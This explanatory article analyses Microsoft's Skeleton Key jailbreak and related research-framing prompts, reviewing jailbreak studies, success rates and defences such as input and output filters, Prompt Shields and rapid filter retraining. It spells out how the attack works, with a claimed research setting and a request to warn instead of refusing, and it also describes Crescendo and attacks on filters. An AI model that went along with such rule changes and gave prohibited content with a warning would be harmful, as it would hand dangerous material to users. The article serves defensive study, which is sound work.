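# Microsoft's "Skeleton Key" Jailbreak and Claims of a Research or Educational Setting

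## Refusals, jailbreaks and the "research experiment" prompts of 2023

Skeleton Key, which Microsoft disclosed in June 2024, was a way to get AI chat models to answer requests they normally refuse. The user claimed a safe educational or research setting and asked the model to attach a warning to its answer instead of refusing. Prompts that presented a forbidden question as research were already circulating a year earlier, and a group of academics had counted how often they worked. Their numbers are hard to interpret without knowing what a refusal is and where it comes from.

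### Where refusals come from

A chat model learns to write by predicting text from a huge collection, which includes material its developer does not want it to pass on. The developer therefore trains it afterwards to refuse some requests. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, used to do this. OpenAI wrote a policy for each kind of sensitive content and rewarded the model in training according to whether it refused correctly, so the model learned either to comply in full or to decline outright. Under the older policy on wrongdoing, the model was supposed to judge the request alone and refuse if it sought instructions for wrongdoing or looked too much like a request that did. Yuan and colleagues consider this approach appropriate for early models such as GPT-4 at its launch in 2023.

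In the sample used for *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how models word their refusals, 72% of the 144 bare refusals from OpenAI's GPT-4o were identical.

Refusal training is also brittle. Yuan and colleagues asked o3, a later OpenAI model with refusal training, for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic material in two different wordings. It answered in full when the request read like an engineering exercise, but refused in a single line when the wording was slightly blunter. They argue that refusal training emphasizes when to refuse and neglects what an unsafe answer looks like, so a change of wording can turn a refusal into an answer even when the information requested is the same. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment*, which describes a newer training method, acknowledges that models still refuse harmless requests as well as complying with malicious ones.

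More training narrows these gaps but doesn't close them. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that no training process can cover every situation that arises in real use, and that a model rarely knows a user's full circumstances or intent. The second limitation matters most for research framings, which claim that a request serves research or education. The model receives this claim only as text in the conversation and cannot check it. If training has taught the model to judge requests by their apparent intent, the claim can still affect whether it complies.

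Developers who build an application on top of a model can add a system message, a set of instructions separate from what the user types. In its developer documentation, Microsoft describes the system message as the highest-level set of instructions in a conversation but warns that it does not guarantee compliance. The model's behavior can change when the user's text conflicts with the system message, especially in long conversations. Microsoft says that even system messages written for safety are "still fallible".

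Training and system messages work only if the model acts on them. Filters are separate programs that run outside the model. An input filter checks what goes into the model, and an output filter checks what comes out before the user sees it. According to Microsoft's *How Azure AI Content Safety helps protect users*, the company's commercial filter gives potentially harmful content an estimated severity score, and each customer decides whether to block or flag it. One advantage of an output filter is that it can judge the answer itself, whatever story the user told to get it.

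A jailbreak is user input meant to make a model produce what its developer trained it to refuse. It doesn't teach the model anything. Microsoft's *Mitigating Skeleton Key, a new type of generative AI jailbreak technique* explains that all jailbreaks narrow the gap between what a model can do and what it is willing to do.

### The catalogue of 78 prompts

Liu, Deng and colleagues made the first systematic count in *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering*, posted on 23 May 2023, about a year before Microsoft tested Skeleton Key. They took 78 jailbreak prompts from a single website, which claimed to have the largest collection on the internet. Each prompt was a template with a gap for a question. They wrote 40 questions, five for each of eight scenarios that OpenAI's usage policy prohibited: illegal activities, harmful content, fraud, adult content, violations of privacy, "unlawful practices"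 (mostly unqualified legal, financial or medical advice), political campaigning, and high-risk government decisions such as policing and asylum.

The researchers then put every question into every prompt five times on each of the two models that ran ChatGPT at the time, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. The 31,200 queries cost $402.21. They judged the answers by hand.

Three of them also sorted the prompts independently, compared results and settled on ten patterns in three types. *Pretending* puts the forbidden question inside a game or a scene but keeps the purpose of the conversation the same. *Attention shifting* changes both the setting and the purpose by giving the model another task, such as translating or continuing a text, that produces the forbidden answer as a by-product. *Privilege escalation* asks the model to drop its restrictions, for instance by acting as if it had a special mode without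 any. Many prompts belonged to more than one type. Pretending appeared in 76 of the 78, which Liu and colleagues attributed partly to convenience, since inventing a scene takes less skill than building a puzzle out of code or translation.

"Research experiment" is one of the patterns within pretending. Liu and colleagues define it as a prompt that mimics a scientific experiment. In their example, the model plays a doctor who is running an experiment, and the forbidden question becomes the experiment's objective. The name can be slightly misleading, because the experiment in that example is part of the invented scene and the user does not claim to be a researcher in real life.

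Liu and colleagues say the experiment prompt works because ChatGPT "perceives itself as conducting the experiment" and takes its answers to serve only the experiment, with no bearing on the real world. This is plausible for one example, but the study didn't test it. The researchers recorded which prompts succeeded, but they did not remove the experiment from a prompt to see whether it still worked. The brittleness that Yuan and colleagues found offers a simpler explanation, which doesn't assume that the model believed anything: a forbidden question inside a scene about an experiment looks less like the requests the model had learned to refuse.

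### What the counts can support

The research experiment pattern got a prohibited answer in 371 of 400 attempts, an attack success rate of 92.75%. This rate overstates the jailbreak's effect, as do the rates for every other pattern, because the models answered every question in two of the eight scenarios with or without a jailbreak. Those scenarios were political campaigning and high-risk government decisions, both of which OpenAI's policy prohibited. Excluding them lowers the rate for research experiment to 90.3% (271 of 300 attempts) and the rate for character role play, the most common pattern, from 87.4% to 83.2%.

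Research experiment beat role play by seven points, but its figure seems to rest on just two of the 78 prompts, judging by the attempt counts. On one model, a single prompt accounts for 25 attempts in each scenario (five questions, five rounds). Research experiment has 50 attempts per scenario, which means either two prompts on one model or one prompt on both. Two prompts on one model is the likelier reading because the translation pattern has only 25 attempts per scenario, which would be half a prompt if the counts covered both models.

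The figures for each pattern seem to describe GPT-3.5 Turbo alone, because role play has 1,539 successes on illegal activities, more than the 1,358 that all 78 prompts together achieved on GPT-4.

These are inferences from the denominators, but the researchers' revised study has since confirmed the number of prompts. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering*, published in July 2024, reports two "research experiment" prompts. One of them also used role play and a pattern called "assumed responsibility", so only one used the research experiment pattern alone.

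The table shows all ten patterns, with rates worked out from the 2023 counts.

| Pattern | Type | Prompts | Success, all eight scenarios | Success, six restricted scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulate jailbreaking | Privilege escalation | 2 | 93.5% | 91.3% |
| Superior model | Privilege escalation | 10 | 93.3% | 91.1% |
| Research experiment | Pretending | 2 | 92.8% | 90.3% |
| Translation | Attention shifting | 1 | 89.5% | 86.0% |
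| Assumed responsibility | Pretending | 62 | 88.1% | 84.1% |
| Character role play | Pretending | 70 | 87.4% | 83.2% |
| Sudo mode | Privilege escalation | 2 | 85.0% | 80.0% |
| Text continuation | Attention shifting | 3 | 79.8% | 73.1% |
| Logical reasoning | Attention shifting | 2 | 71.8% | 62.3% |
| Program execution | Attention shifting | 2 | 69.0% | 58.7% |

The 400 attempts repeated the same two prompts. They give a good estimate of how those prompts did on that model, but almost no idea of how research experiment prompts do in general, because prompts that look alike can have very different success rates. Liu and colleagues tested several versions of one well-known family, "Do Anything Now". Version 5.0 succeeded in 93 of 200 attempts, while version 9.0, dated nine days later, succeeded in all 200. With that much variation inside a single family, a score based on two prompts depends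 heavily on which two the website happened to hold.

The success rate of "research experiment" prompts also varied widely by category. Of their 29 failures, 23 involved unlawful practices, where they succeeded in only 27 of 50 attempts and did worse than role play. They never failed on illegal activities or harmful content.

The revised study gives some idea of how reliable such a ranking is. Liu and colleagues ran the same 78 prompts on later versions of the models, and the order changed considerably. On GPT-3.5, simulate jailbreaking fell from first place to near the bottom, at 50%, while program execution rose from last to third. Research experiment still ranked high, coming first on GPT-3.5, at 82%, and third on GPT-4, at a much lower 32%. This is some evidence for its effectiveness, but it comes from the same two prompts. A success also doesn't mean that anyone got usable instructions,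 because the researchers checked whether the model gave a coherent response, not whether the response was accurate or feasible.

The evidence that jailbreaks as a whole work is much stronger. In the 2023 study, GPT-4 answered none of 25 plain questions about illegal activities. With the same questions inside jailbreak prompts, it answered 1,358 of 1,950, or 69.6%. With only 25 attempts in the baseline, a true rate of about one in ten could still produce a zero, but chance can't reasonably explain a gap this large. Harmful content was the best defended scenario, and even there prohibited answers rose from 1 in 25 to 882 in 1,950. Across the six scenarios that OpenAI did restrict, GPT-4 gave prohibited answers to 5% of plain questions and 66% of jailbroken ones.

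Liu and colleagues' 2023 paper overstates how often jailbreaks succeeded on GPT-4. They write that the average success rate "remains high at 87.20%", but their own counts by scenario add up to 11,638 successes in 15,600 attempts, or 74.6%. The 87.2% figure is for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had 13,603 successes in the same number of attempts. Presumably someone copied the wrong average into the text. The jailbreak success rate on GPT-4 was still high, but about 13 percentage points lower than on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

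Liu and colleagues suggested retraining models to connect jailbreak prompts with the prohibited results they lead to, and filtering both inputs and outputs. They thought an input filter could catch jailbreak prompts because these "often follow specific patterns". But their own history of "Do Anything Now" shows how hard it is to keep up with those patterns. They attribute the weaker results of its older versions to OpenAI having learned to recognize and ban them, by which time the people writing the prompts had moved on to new versions.

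## What Microsoft disclosed in June 2024

Mark Russinovich, the chief technology officer of Microsoft's cloud business Azure, discovered Skeleton Key by accident. He told the story in *Mark Russinovich Talks Jailbreaks* (2024), an episode of the Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast. One Sunday evening he was trying out Llama 3, then a new model from Meta, and asked about its system message. The model replied that it had none but did have guidelines. Russinovich asked whether it could modify them, and it said yes. He then asked it to attach warnings to harmful answers instead of withholding them, citing research as the reason. After that it answered questions it should have refused. Russinovich first took this for a gap in Meta's safety training, but the approach also worked on models from several other companies.

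Microsoft tested the technique in April and May 2024. Russinovich first presented it publicly in a talk on AI security at Build 2024, Microsoft's developer conference, where he covered it briefly and called it Master Key. The podcast followed on 19 June. His post introducing the name Skeleton Key came out on 26 June, a date confirmed by ITPro's *Microsoft warns 'Skeleton Key' can crack popular AI models for dangerous outputs*. Despite the similar name, *MasterKey* (2023) is an unrelated research project in which a language model wrote jailbreak prompts automatically.

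Microsoft says it shared the findings with the affected vendors before publication but gives no date. Russinovich had discussed the technique at Build and on the podcast before the post appeared, so it is unclear whether the vendors heard about it before the public did.

### A change of rules, followed by direct requests

Microsoft published only one detailed example, as the trade publication CPO Magazine pointed out. A user asks how to make a Molotov cocktail, and the model refuses. The user then claims to be in a safe educational setting and asks the model to update its behavior by giving a warning instead of refusing. The model acknowledges the new rule and gives the instructions with a warning. From then on, according to Microsoft, the user can ask directly for other prohibited content and get it with a warning.

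Microsoft describes the behavior-update request as asking the model to "augment, rather than change" its guidelines. The user doesn't tell the model to drop its rules or pretend to be a different AI. The user concedes that some answers will be offensive, harmful or illegal to act on, and only proposes another way of handling them.

When a chat model replies that it has updated its rules, the model itself is unchanged, and the new rule exists only as text in that conversation. But the model generates each reply from the conversation so far, which now includes the reply accepting the rule, so the effect can last for the rest of the conversation, though a new conversation starts without it.

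Microsoft contrasted this with Crescendo, a multi-turn jailbreak that Russinovich had helped to discover. *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024) describes how it works. The user opens with a harmless general question on a related subject, then asks for more about something in the model's reply. Each step is small and looks innocent. The user never has to name the prohibited goal because the model's own text supplies the details. The paper compares this to the foot-in-the-door sales technique.

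Crescendo and Skeleton Key both take several messages, but a Crescendo user has to work toward each goal gradually, whereas a Skeleton Key user negotiates once and then asks for anything outright. Skeleton Key's directness also exposes it to input filters, which can detect the claim and the behavior-update request in the text. Russinovich said on the podcast that Crescendo is very hard to stop with input filters, since they look for signs that the user wants something harmful and a Crescendo user shows very few.

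### Seven models and one exception

Microsoft reported that Skeleton Key worked on seven models from six companies:

- Llama 3 70B Instruct (Meta)
- Gemini Pro (Google)
- GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o (OpenAI)
- Mistral Large (Mistral)
- Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic)
- Command R Plus (Cohere)

The tests covered explosives, bioweapons, political content, self-harm, racism, drugs, graphic sex and violence. Microsoft said all the affected models "complied fully and without censorship", adding only the warning.

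On the podcast, Russinovich named Gemini Ultra, a larger Google model, whereas the post lists Gemini Pro. He may have tested both or misremembered. He also said that some models were less compliant than Llama 3 at first, but complied after a fuller claim about the setting and the ethical training of the people involved. This is the best available evidence that the research framing had an effect beyond that of the behavior-update request, but it is only an anecdote, and the original version had already mentioned research.

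OpenAI's GPT-4 resisted the behavior-update request when it came in the user's message but complied when it came in the system message. Most applications built on GPT-4 don't let users write the system message, but anyone who uses the model directly through OpenAI's API can. Microsoft concluded that GPT-4's separation of the system message from the user's text was "successfully reducing attackers' ability to override behavior".

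An earlier experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) tested a role-play jailbreak called Evil Confidant on GPT-4 with 32 harmful requests. GPT-4 gave no prohibited answers when they entered the jailbreak as a user, but it gave them for 53% of the requests when they used it as the system message. GPT-4 was evidently much more likely to follow the same text when it seemed to come from the developer.

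Separation can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o also take a system message separately from the user's text, and Skeleton Key worked on both. Models seem to resist the attack better when training has taught them more firmly to treat the two differently. OpenAI may also have trained GPT-4 more against this kind of attack. Russinovich recalled that when Microsoft was preparing Bing Chat in early 2023, its red team found new ways to break GPT-4 every few days and passed them to OpenAI, which used them to strengthen the model. Microsoft did not distinguish between these explanations in its post.

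GPT-4's resistance was also specific to Skeleton Key. Russinovich and colleagues had used Crescendo to jailbreak GPT-4 on all ten tasks they tried by hand.

### How strong is the evidence?

The post contains no success rates. Microsoft didn't disclose how many requests it made in each category, how many attempts each one took, or who decided whether an answer counted as full compliance. The phrase "all the affected models" is partly circular, since a model counts as affected only if the jailbreak worked on it.

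Two months earlier, Russinovich and colleagues had reported their Crescendo results in much more detail than Microsoft gave for Skeleton Key, which makes those results easier to dispute. They listed the outcome for every combination of model and task, making at most four attempts at each. Crescendo succeeded in 69 of 70 combinations, failing only when they asked Gemini Ultra for a drug recipe. In two of the 69, an output filter in Google's service had caught the answer, and they confirmed the result by querying the model without the filter.

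The missing details can change a result greatly. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested eight attacks on three open-weight models and scored the answers in different ways. Attacks written in less common languages succeeded 96.0% of the time when scored by a simple keyword check, but only 2.7% when graded by another language model with stricter instructions. When Nguyen and colleagues sent each request 100 times unchanged, the stricter grader still counted a success for half of the requests, so repeated attempts can make a jailbreak look effective even when it adds little.

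Microsoft's basic finding is still credible. The company was reporting a weakness in products it sells, including OpenAI's models on Azure, and had little reason to invent one. Seven models from six companies is also a broad sample for a technique that one person found. The evidence supports the claim that Skeleton Key could get prohibited answers from all seven. It doesn't show that the technique worked every time, or equally well on bioweapons and political content. Microsoft also didn't say whether the answers were accurate, and accuracy matters far more in weapons instructions than in political rants.

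There was little independent testing of Microsoft's claims. TechRadar's *AI models could be hacked* included a quick trial in which Gemini complied and ChatGPT refused, but a single try at a consumer product, possibly after a fix, is weak evidence about either model. Most of the press repeated Microsoft's account. The articles in ITPro, Redmondmag (*Microsoft Finds Multiple AI Models Susceptible to 'Skeleton Key' Attacks*) and Dark Reading (*Dangerous AI Workaround*) contain no reply from Meta, Google, OpenAI or any other affected vendor, the companies best placed to confirm or dispute that account.

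Microsoft said that an attacker must already have legitimate access to the model, and that the jailbreak doesn't expose other users' data, give the attacker control of the system or let anyone extract data from it. On the podcast, host Sherrod DeGrippo said that instructions for the standard example, the Molotov cocktail, are easy to find online anyway.

These limits apply only to the jailbreak itself, and the risk is greater when a company lets a model make decisions. Microsoft warned that Skeleton Key could also override a model's usual decision-making rules. Russinovich compared a language model to a bright, eager and very junior employee who can be talked into breaking company policy, and whom nobody would let approve a million-dollar purchase. In *When AI chatbots break bad*, Chenta Lee, IBM's chief architect of threat intelligence, told Brodsky that researchers had persuaded a company's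 virtual agent to offer huge unauthorized discounts.

Lee was less worried about Skeleton Key than about attacks that need only one message. For example, a job applicant could hide instructions in a résumé that an AI hiring system will read, but would have no chance to send a second message. This is a fair point about priorities, but in that situation the attacker isn't the person talking to the model.

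### Why a warning might succeed where a plain request fails

In 2023, Wei and colleagues proposed an explanation for jailbreaks that fits Skeleton Key well. Developers train a chat model to predict text, follow instructions and stay safe, and these goals usually don't conflict. A jailbreak can exploit what Wei and colleagues call *competing objectives* by arranging the conversation so that refusing would go against the model's training to follow instructions or to continue text in a likely way.

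Wei and colleagues tested the idea with two simple attacks on GPT-4, using the same 32 harmful requests. In one, they told the model to begin its reply with an enthusiastic opening. It gave 7 prohibited answers, compared with 2 when the required opening was a neutral greeting and 1 when there was no jailbreak. They reason that the model follows the instruction because it looks harmless, and then continues with an answer because refusals rarely follow such openings in its training text. In the other attack, they banned apologies, disclaimers and the usual words of refusal. The model gave 8 prohibited answers, and none when they reversed the rules. These numbers are small, but the comparisons show that the particular instructions made a difference.

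By the same reasoning, each step of Skeleton Key makes a refusal a little less likely. A request to add warnings looks harmless and even responsible, so a model trained to follow instructions tends to agree. Once it has agreed, a refusal would contradict its own previous message. When the user then asks for something prohibited, the reply has to open with a warning, and a warning is usually followed by the thing it warns about.

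Wei and colleagues forbade disclaimers in the second of those 2023 attacks, while Russinovich asked for them in Skeleton Key. Both approaches got prohibited answers, so a disclaimer doesn't seem to offer much protection in itself. The model may have learned to associate warnings with careful behavior, in which case adding one could satisfy part of its safety training without stopping the harmful content.

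All this is interpretation. Microsoft published no analysis of what happened inside the models, and Wei and colleagues call the support for their own hypothesis indirect because they had no access to the internals of GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) lists claims of a research or educational purpose as examples of competing objectives, and *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates the same class with a harmful request disguised as an educational inquiry. These examples illustrate the theory but do not test Skeleton Key.

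A rival explanation is what Wei and colleagues call *mismatched generalization*. Safety training covers fewer situations than the rest of a model's training, so the model can fail to refuse an unfamiliar kind of harmful request. Perhaps the developers had trained their models to refuse harmful questions and familiar role play, but had never shown them a polite request to revise their guidelines. That would be close to Russinovich's first guess about Llama 3. It would also make the weakness easier to repair, since developers could add examples of such requests to the training. Competing objectives would be harder to remove because the goals themselves conflict. Russinovich said on the podcast that susceptibility to jailbreaks is inherent in today's models and can't be fixed.

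Neither explanation predicts which models will fail. GPT-4 was vulnerable to Wei and colleagues' attacks in 2023 but resisted Skeleton Key in 2024. Its successor, GPT-4o, was vulnerable to Skeleton Key.

### Was it new?

Brodsky wrote that Skeleton Key "isn't as novel as it might seem", but gave no earlier example to support this. The article quotes Lee calling the technique unique because it needs several interactions, but Crescendo also needs several. Comparing Skeleton Key with jailbreaks that researchers had already catalogued makes a stronger case against its novelty. Microsoft drew no such comparison and classed Skeleton Key under a label of its own, "Explicit: forced instruction-following", so the comparison below is an analysis of how the descriptions match.

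The claimed setting resembles the "research experiment" pattern that Liu and colleagues identified in 2023. But the experiment in their example is part of an invented scene, whereas the Skeleton Key user claims that the real conversation is taking place for research. *Don't Listen To Me* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) sorts 448 jailbreak prompts from websites and forums into patterns. One of these, "Research and Testing", is a closer match. It consists of prompts in which the user claims that the goal is research or testing what the AI can do.

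Such claims were rare and not especially effective. Yu and colleagues put them in a category called "disguised intent", together with prompts that pass off the request as a joke. The category had only 10 of the 448 prompts, and its average success rate across GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 was 21%, compared with 20% to 29% for the other categories. These rates are generous because any reply short of an outright refusal counted as a success. They also varied by subject, from 4% for explicit content to 39% for misinformation. Dark Reading's summary, that Microsoft could persuade most leading AIs "just by telling them" the information was for research, therefore probably overstates how much the claim helped.

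The behavior-update request is closer to privilege escalation. Liu and colleagues wrote that after privilege escalation the user can ask prohibited questions "without further impediment", and Microsoft describes almost the same result. Skeleton Key achieves it by asking for an amendment that sounds compatible with the existing rules, rather than by invoking a special mode. The taxonomy in *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) also separates the two ingredients, placing claims of academic research among impersonation and fictional scenarios and privilege escalation in a family of its own.

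Of the two parts, the behavior-update request may well contribute more to the jailbreak's success. Yu and colleagues removed pieces of one very effective role-play prompt to see which ones mattered. Deleting the instructions never to refuse cut the prompt's success rate almost in half on misinformation, the only subject they tested this way.

Combining known jailbreak techniques can make them considerably more effective. In Wei and colleagues' tests on GPT-4, the enthusiastic opening succeeded on 22% of requests, the ban on refusal language on 25%, and a text encoding that disguises the request on 34%. All three together succeeded on 56%. A similar effect may explain why Skeleton Key worked so broadly, but Microsoft published no results for either the research claim or the behavior-update request alone.

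## Microsoft's mitigations and a test of fast-adapting filters

Before Microsoft published its post on Skeleton Key, it changed its own products. It used Prompt Shields, its input filter for detecting jailbreaks and similar attacks, to block the technique in the models it manages on Azure, and it updated the software behind its Copilot assistants. It also added Skeleton Key to PyRIT, its toolkit for red teaming (testing a system by attacking it in its owner's interest). The rest of its guidance was for customers who build their own applications.

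The PyRIT addition is the easiest of these changes to inspect. According to Microsoft's programming reference page *pyrit.executor.attack.SkeletonKeyAttack*, the test sends the Skeleton Key message, follows it with a separate prohibited request and scores the reply. Developers can rerun it after each change to an application. The Copilot update is the hardest to assess because Microsoft didn't say whether it had retrained a model, rewritten a system message or added a filter. The post gives no success rates from before and after any of the changes, so outsiders can't tell how much they helped.

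### The four layers Microsoft recommended

Microsoft advised customers to combine an input filter, a system message, an output filter and abuse monitoring. All but the system message work outside the chat model, which matters because the attack relies on what the model is told about the user.

A filter only has to label a piece of text, not give the user a helpful reply as a chat model does. It therefore doesn't need to rely on the user's claim about the setting and can treat that claim as a sign of an attack. An output filter can work without receiving the claim at all.

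A filter that runs separately can still be manipulated. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, got past Llama Guard 2, an input filter that Meta built from a language model, by adding text addressed to the filter. They explain that this worked because the filter still tended to follow instructions. Microsoft wrote that a separate monitoring system "avoids being influenced by malicious instructions". That claim is too confident if the monitoring system is also a language model.

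In Microsoft's example, an input filter's best chance to catch the attack is the message that contains both the research claim and the behavior-update request. The user's later requests are direct and contain no trick, so a jailbreak detector that judges each message alone may let them through. An ordinary filter for harmful content should do better on those requests. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 filtering systems from 17 developers and found that the best ones caught 93–96% of clearly harmful content.

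Microsoft suggested using the system message, which acts inside the model every time it generates a reply, to tell the model to resist attempts to undermine its safety instructions. But Skeleton Key targets this same mechanism, and Microsoft's own diagram of the attack shows the user's prompt overriding the system message. The advice is therefore likely to help more on a model like GPT-4, which resisted the attack in user messages, than on one like GPT-4o.

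A related defense, reminding the model to behave responsibly, has had mixed results. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval*, tested Skeleton Key on three small open-weight models with and without such a reminder. The reminder cut the average attack success rate from 53.4% to 39.5%. It helped with Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B but made no difference with Qwen2.5 7B, where the attack succeeded 42.9% of the time either way.

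An output filter can still stop an answer after the jailbreak has worked on the model, as Google's did with two of the Crescendo answers. But it can only catch what its developer built it to recognize. The main models in Microsoft's content filter cover hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. Microsoft's Skeleton Key tests also included drugs and political content, which don't clearly belong to any of these categories. Peng and colleagues note that output filtering can also add delay and expense, and that it is hard to combine with showing users an answer as the model writes it.

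Abuse monitoring covers a longer period. In its Azure OpenAI service, Microsoft classifies prompts and outputs for harmful content and then looks for patterns in a customer's usage. Someone who uses Skeleton Key to ask one prohibited question after another creates an obvious pattern. But monitoring usually takes effect after the user has the first answers, and one offender may be hard to spot among the thousands of people using a customer's application. Monitoring may also be weaker for some customers, since Microsoft lets those it calls "managed customers" apply to modify it.

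### Prompt Shields today

Microsoft's current documentation lists four classes of attack that Prompt Shields recognizes in a user's message: attempts to change the system's rules, fake conversation turns, role play and encoded text. Skeleton Key fits best under attempts to change the rules. Microsoft's examples of that class are blunter than Skeleton Key, such as telling the model to ignore its rules or to become an assistant without any, but Microsoft says the class includes other requests. Microsoft doesn't mention claims of research or education in any of the four descriptions.

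The protection Prompt Shields gives a customer depends on the settings. In 2024 Microsoft said that Prompt Shields was on by default for models it hosted as a service in its Azure catalog, and recommended the strictest severity threshold. The current documentation describes yes-or-no detection instead, and customers choose whether to block an attack or only annotate it. In annotate mode the system records the attack but still passes the message to the model, so Prompt Shields can correctly detect a Skeleton Key message without stopping it. Microsoft suggests this mode to customers who get too many false alarms.

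The documentation gives no detection rates, and there is little independent evidence about them. Mozilla.ai's reference page *Azure Prompt Shields* mentions an independent 2025 evaluation that found large gaps in hosted detectors, including Prompt Shields, when attackers adapted their prompts. The page describes the result only in general terms and recommends using Prompt Shields as one layer among several.

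Even Microsoft may find it difficult to measure how well a filter works in practice. Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) warn in *CorrectGuard*, a Microsoft paper, that benchmark scores can be a poor guide to real performance, and that privacy commitments often prevent staff from reading users' messages to check a filter's decisions. They ran three open-weight filters, not including Prompt Shields, on 13 public datasets. On average, the filters missed between 46% and 59% of the inputs they should have flagged and wrongly flagged 6% to 10% of harmless ones. These figures are not an estimate for Skeleton Key, because only one of the datasets consists entirely of jailbreaks, and four consist of attacks hidden in documents or other outside material, which these filters may not have been built to catch.

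A customer could use a general-purpose chat model as the filter instead. Waibl and colleagues found that such models had a higher median detection rate for jailbreaks than specialized filters on three of four datasets, and raised fewer false alarms. But they were slower, and the leading proprietary ones cost ten to a hundred times as much.

### Teaching a filter from one example

Microsoft added a defense against Skeleton Key after one of its executives found the technique. Peng and colleagues, including researchers from Anthropic, tested how well such repairs could work in general. They started from the view that no existing defense stops every jailbreak, and tested how much a filter could improve after its operator saw one successful example of a new jailbreak.

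They used six attack strategies, including Skeleton Key, and made an altered version of each to imitate attackers who adapt to a new defense.

| Strategy | How it works | Altered version |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | Another language model keeps rewriting a request until the target answers | Adds translation, misspellings and stray characters |
| ReNeLLM | Places the request inside a task such as completing code or a table | Uses a paragraph to complete instead |
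| Skeleton Key | Asks the target to warn instead of refusing | Also tells the target to begin by agreeing |
| Many-shot jailbreaking | Fills the conversation with examples of a model giving harmful answers | Uses more examples |
| Crescendo | Another language model leads up to the request over several messages | Encodes the user's messages |
| Cipher | Encodes the request | Uses Morse code |

The altered Skeleton Key borrows the enthusiastic opening that Wei and colleagues had tested in 2023.

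The targets were GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, each with Llama Guard 2 as its input filter. For each strategy, Peng and colleagues had another language model, Llama 3.1 70B, summarize how one successful jailbreak worked and then write similar prompts for other harmful requests, with 1,000 attempts per strategy. They then trained the filter on these variants and an equal number of harmless prompts, leaving the chat models unchanged.

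The retrained filter reduced the average attack success rate by 99.6% on the familiar versions and by 93.6% on the altered ones. These are relative reductions, so if 50% of all the altered attacks had succeeded before, about 3% of them would still succeed afterwards. The averages cover all six strategies on all three targets, except for many-shot jailbreaking on GPT-4o, where it never worked. Neither figure is specific to Skeleton Key, which could have done better or worse than the average.

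Most of the improvement depended on the generated variants. When the researchers trained the filter on repeated copies of the original examples, attacks succeeded about 12% of the time across familiar and altered versions combined, compared with about 1.3% when they used the full set of variants. They also had a language model write text-matching rules for each attack. The rules worked well on familiar attacks but lost much more of their effect on altered ones. Successive versions of "Do Anything Now" had already caused the same problem for pattern matching.

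### The cost to harmless users

Peng and colleagues measured how much the defenses increased refusals of harmless requests. They used WildChat, a collection of real messages to ChatGPT, and kept only material that had passed moderation tools. All five defenses they tried increased refusals. The retrained filter had the smallest effect, which they call minimal.

The filter may well refuse more harmless requests in practice than it did in this test. The researchers set its threshold to keep refusals level on the training data, and the harmless half of that data also came from WildChat. They acknowledge that the filter may have done well partly because it had adapted to this collection. Moderated chat messages also include few of the harmless requests that a filter is most likely to refuse, such as a chemist's question about explosives.

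The generated variants may add to this problem. In one Skeleton Key variant that Peng and colleagues show as a failure, the language model kept the claimed research setting and the behavior-update request but replaced the harmful goal with a request for a harmless device. If many variants failed this way, the filter would learn to react to the framing regardless of what the user wanted. That might stop more jailbreaks, but it would also stop more real researchers, since a filter is no better than a chat model at telling the two apart by their text. The study didn't test this.

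### When a fast repair is enough

Peng and colleagues say a fast repair helps only if someone notices the jailbreak in time and the developer can update the system quickly. Their experiment assumed that the operator could recognize harmful answers after sending them. They also warn that the approach may be inadequate where a single answer can cause serious harm, and that attackers who know how the filter learns may find ways around it. Skeleton Key was a favorable case by these standards because the person who found it worked for a company that wanted it fixed, whereas someone looking for bioweapon instructions would have had no reason to report it.

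Chen and colleagues object that repeated retraining is expensive and can make a language model lose earlier abilities. This is less of a problem for Peng and colleagues' method, which retrains only the filter, not the chat model. Chen and colleagues' alternative requires no retraining. It stores example attacks with safe replies and shows the model the four examples most similar to each new request before it answers.

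With 100 Skeleton Key examples in the store, the jailbreak's average success rate on the three small models fell from 53.4% to 20.4%. It fell to 10.2% on Llama 3.1 but only to 32.6% on Qwen2.5. When the researchers showed Qwen2.5 three examples instead of four, Skeleton Key succeeded 43.9% of the time, slightly more often than with no defense. With about 100 test prompts per model, such a small difference means little, but the defense clearly didn't work reliably on Qwen2.5. The defense also increased total running time on a standard knowledge test from 48.9 to 81.4 seconds.

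### Multi-turn attacks in 2026

Larger and newer models are still vulnerable to attacks in long conversations. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a study for the network equipment company Cisco, tested 15 proprietary models with 30,090 single prompts and 6,986 multi-turn attacks. Success rates ranged from 2.2% to 64.9% for single prompts and from 7.9% to 88.3% for multi-turn attacks. The table shows seven of the models.

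| Model | Single prompts | Several turns |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |

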